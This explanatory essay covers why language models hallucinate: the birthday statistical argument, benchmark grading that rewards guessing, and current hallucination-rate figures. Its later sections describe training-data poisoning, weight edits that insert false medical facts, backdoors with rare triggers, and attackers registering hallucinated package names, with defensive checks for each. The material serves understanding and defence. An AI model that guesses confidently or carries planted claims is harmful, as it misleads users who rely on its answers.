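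Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern, so knowing a million of them is no help with the next one. Suppose a training corpus contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next such statement concerns somebody new is about the same as the share of single mentions, here 20%. For these people the model can only guess, and a guess is wrong 364 times in 365. If it states birthdays as readily as its training text does, it will be wrong about

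20% × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%

of the time. The people mentioned once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Their number indicates how many others the corpus leaves out altogether.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this that holds with at least 99% probability for any training method. With *N* training examples and a share *sr* of single mentions, the error rate is at least

*sr* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

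With *sr* at 20% and perfect calibration, this guarantees an error rate of at least 18.9% for a billion examples but only 7.7% for a million, so the bound is strong only for large collections of facts. For those, it is close to the best possible, since the paper also describes a method whose error rate is about *sr*.

Some errors have other causes. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Counting letters follows a learnable pattern, but the model processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spells the word and counts correctly. Training text also contains false statements, which a model may repeat.

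### Why the habit survives post-training

Kalai and colleagues dispute the claim, made by several writers, that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is hard to fault. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know", never hallucinates. By the inequality, such a program must be badly calibrated in their sense. Pretraining discourages this miscalibration, but post-training doesn't have to. The theorem therefore explains where hallucination comes from but doesn't set a minimum hallucination rate for a finished assistant.

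"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucination in finished assistants to the way benchmarks are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a developer who wants high scores has a reason to train a model that always guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave partial credit.

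They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *c* of being right then earns, on average,

*c* − (1 − *c*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *c* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. They want this in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would do little to offset all the others.

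This is a plausible account of developers' incentives, but the paper doesn't compare the same model trained under both kinds of grading. Later experiments suggest that people can change how readily a model guesses without teaching it new facts. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports that scaling up one internal quantity made ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, less likely to answer when they should have abstained. The rate of such answers fell from 38.0% to 14.7% in one Qwen model, but only from 43.3% to 40.9% in one Gemma model. Scaling the quantity much further undid most or all of the gain in eight of the ten models.

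Plain instructions can also work. In a 50-question test of two now-old models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that instructions to abstain eliminated invented answers but also made the models decline 10% of the questions they could have answered.

### What current rates measure

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, makes the same complaint about grading. Its own test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, gives one point for a correct answer, takes one away for a wrong answer, and leaves the score unchanged if the model declines. The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

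wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 59% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it didn't get right. A much smaller share of all its answers is false.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and two Gemini models. The table also includes Claude Fable 5.2, which leads the test. The table's last two columns and the figures marked "about" follow from the published scores if partly right answers count as unanswered.

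| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | Between 65% and 79% | 12–21% | 14–24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | About 57% | 79% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | About 65% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |

The range for Astra reflects its rank, since only Fable answers more questions correctly. The last column matters most to someone who has just received an answer, and it can rank models differently from the hallucination rate. Opus has a lower hallucination rate than Fable but gives more wrong answers, because it answers fewer questions correctly. The questions are hard, so users who ask easier ones should find fewer errors.

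The rates also depend heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon's rate at 15% in September, on an earlier version of the test. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones, and the rate fell to 4%. Faulty questions may account for some of the drop, since much of the measured rate for a model that rarely guesses would come from questions with a wrong official answer. Rates also vary with a model's settings, and Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

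Developers' own figures can differ greatly from these. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it first published a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for the same model. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis evidently measured different things, so their figures are hard to interpret without knowing how each defined the rate.

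GPT-6 Astra's predecessor had a hallucination rate of 92% on the firm's measure, so developers can bring the rate down a long way. They now have more reason to, because the latest version of Artificial Analysis's main index gives avoiding hallucination 5% of the weight and accuracy on the same questions 10%. If the 5% component is simply 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with Opus's figures would gain from an extra guess only when it was more than about 83% likely to be right. This scoring is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but it applies to only one of the index's nine tests.

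### How a backdoor differs

Anyone can measure hallucination by asking a model ordinary questions and checking the answers. If 70 of 1,000 answers are false, a user who asks similar questions can expect about 7% of the answers to be false. The same test would almost always miss a backdoor with a rare trigger, as in the earlier example of 10,000 clean tests.

Hallucination and backdoors therefore weaken a user's grounds for belief in different ways. If 7% of similar answers have been false because of hallucination, a user who relies on the model's record can be about 93% confident in a new answer and decide whether that is enough for the purpose. With a backdoor, that record is little evidence about the answer that matters, because someone else has chosen which answers will be false.

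For most answers, hallucination is still a far bigger reason for doubt than a backdoor. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, and that backdoor falsified every answer, it would raise the average chance of a false answer by at most 0.1 percentage points. The one in 1,000 is an assumption, but even if the true rate were ten times higher, the increase would be at most 1 percentage point, still well below 7%. The risk from backdoors is concentrated in answers that somebody would profit from changing, such as the account number for a payment or the server that a program contacts. Hallucination is most common for obscure facts, whether or not anyone would profit from a false answer.

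Invented details also tend to vary. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, none correct. A user who had asked all three would have known something was wrong. A model backdoored to give one particular answer would probably give it every time, and a user could easily mistake that consistency for knowledge.

### Falsehoods that someone planted

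A model's false answer can look like an ordinary error and still be the result of an attack. In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Daniel Alber and colleagues poisoned medical training text with false claims. Their models gave false medical answers without any trigger, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Kalai and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models repeat errors in their training data. A model stores planted claims the same way it stores any others, so its answers may not show which errors were deliberate.

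Editing the weights can have a similar effect. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes inserting false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

Unsurprisingly, benchmark scores stay about the same. If an exam has 1,000 questions and the planted claims affect three of them, the model's score falls by 0.3 percentage points. For a model that gets 70% right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.4 points either way.

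A planted claim is easier to find than a backdoor with a secret trigger, because it appears in answers to normal questions about its subject. A hospital could list the 500 drug interactions that matter most to it and check the model's answer about each. This would catch a false claim about any of them, whether an attacker planted it or the model hallucinated it.

The birthday argument suggests that the obscure facts most exposed to hallucination would also be the easiest to poison. Einstein's birthday appears so often in training text that a few false pages would have little effect. If a fact appears only once, an attacker could outnumber the true statement with two false comments. This is only an inference, and post-training may weaken what the attacker planted, as it did with the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments.

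### Packages that don't exist

Attackers can also exploit hallucination without touching the training data or the weights. Programmers often install packages of ready-made code from public libraries such as PyPI, and coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Installing one fails unless someone has registered its name, which most public libraries let anyone do. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes how attackers can query popular models at scale, collect the names of the nonexistent packages they recommend most often and register those names first. The next programmer who follows the same recommendation installs the attacker's code.

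The result is much like a backdoored coding assistant, except that the attacker and the model's developer never had any contact. The attacker doesn't choose the name and has to rely on the model generating it again for other users.

The best-known measurements come from Joseph Spracklen and colleagues, who presented them at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models on about 40,000 programming questions and collected more than a million package recommendations. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that the rate of invented package names in the Spracklen study and another early one depended on the model, its size and the programming language.

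In August 2026, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* reported that 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models didn't exist. The rate would have been 32.3% without a correction for modules that come with Python and need no installation. This average is a poor guide to the large assistants that most programmers use, because some of the models were very small. For one with 1.5 billion weights, 48,330 of the 100,896 recommended packages (48%) didn't exist.

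Letting the models look up packages before answering cut the rate to 11.5%, the lowest rate among the seven alternatives tested. Three of the others raised it, one of them to 32.3%.

Checking that a recommended package exists is a good way to catch a hallucination, but it fails once an attacker has registered the name. *PackMonitor*, which checks the model's output as it is generated to prevent invented names, has the same weakness if its list of real packages comes straight from the public registry, because the attacker's package would be on it. A list of packages that the firm has reviewed is safer, and would also stop a backdoored assistant from installing an attacker's package, though not from writing harmful code itself.

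### Which checks help with both

| Check | Hallucination | Backdoor or planted claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the answer with an independent source | Catches false claims that the source covers | Does the same, unless the attacker has reached the source |
| Allow only reviewed packages | Blocks invented names | Blocks the attacker's package |
| Test on a random sample of ordinary questions | Measures the rate | Usually misses it |
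| Ask again and compare the answers | Often exposes invented details | A planted answer may stay the same |
| Train the model to abstain when unsure | Reduces guessing | Probably little effect, since the planted answer isn't a guess |
| Verify signatures and provenance | No effect | Narrows down who could have planted something |

Checking a claim against a source works regardless of why the claim is false. The user has to open the source, though, because a model can invent citations as easily as other facts. The choice of source also matters, because a chatbot that searches the web may find the same planted page that poisoned its training data, and the page would then seem to confirm the answer. A drug's official label or a software project's own documentation is much harder for a stranger to alter.

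Search doesn't fully prevent hallucination either. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces false answers, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing conclusive. Search also doesn't help much with mistakes in counting or calculation.

Checking an answer with a second model costs less than having a person check it. Both models may repeat the same planted claim, but the second should catch many of the first's hallucinations, because two models are unlikely to invent the same detail, as the three dissertation titles suggest.

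Nobody can check every answer, and hallucination and deliberate tampering call for different ways of choosing which ones to check. Suppose a model gives a firm 5,000 answers in a month and the firm checks 100 at random. If 7% of the answers are false, the sample will contain about seven false ones, enough to roughly estimate the rate. If an attacker has changed a single answer, the sample has a 2% chance of including it. To catch it, the firm has to identify the answers an attacker would want to change, such as payment details and security settings, and check them all.
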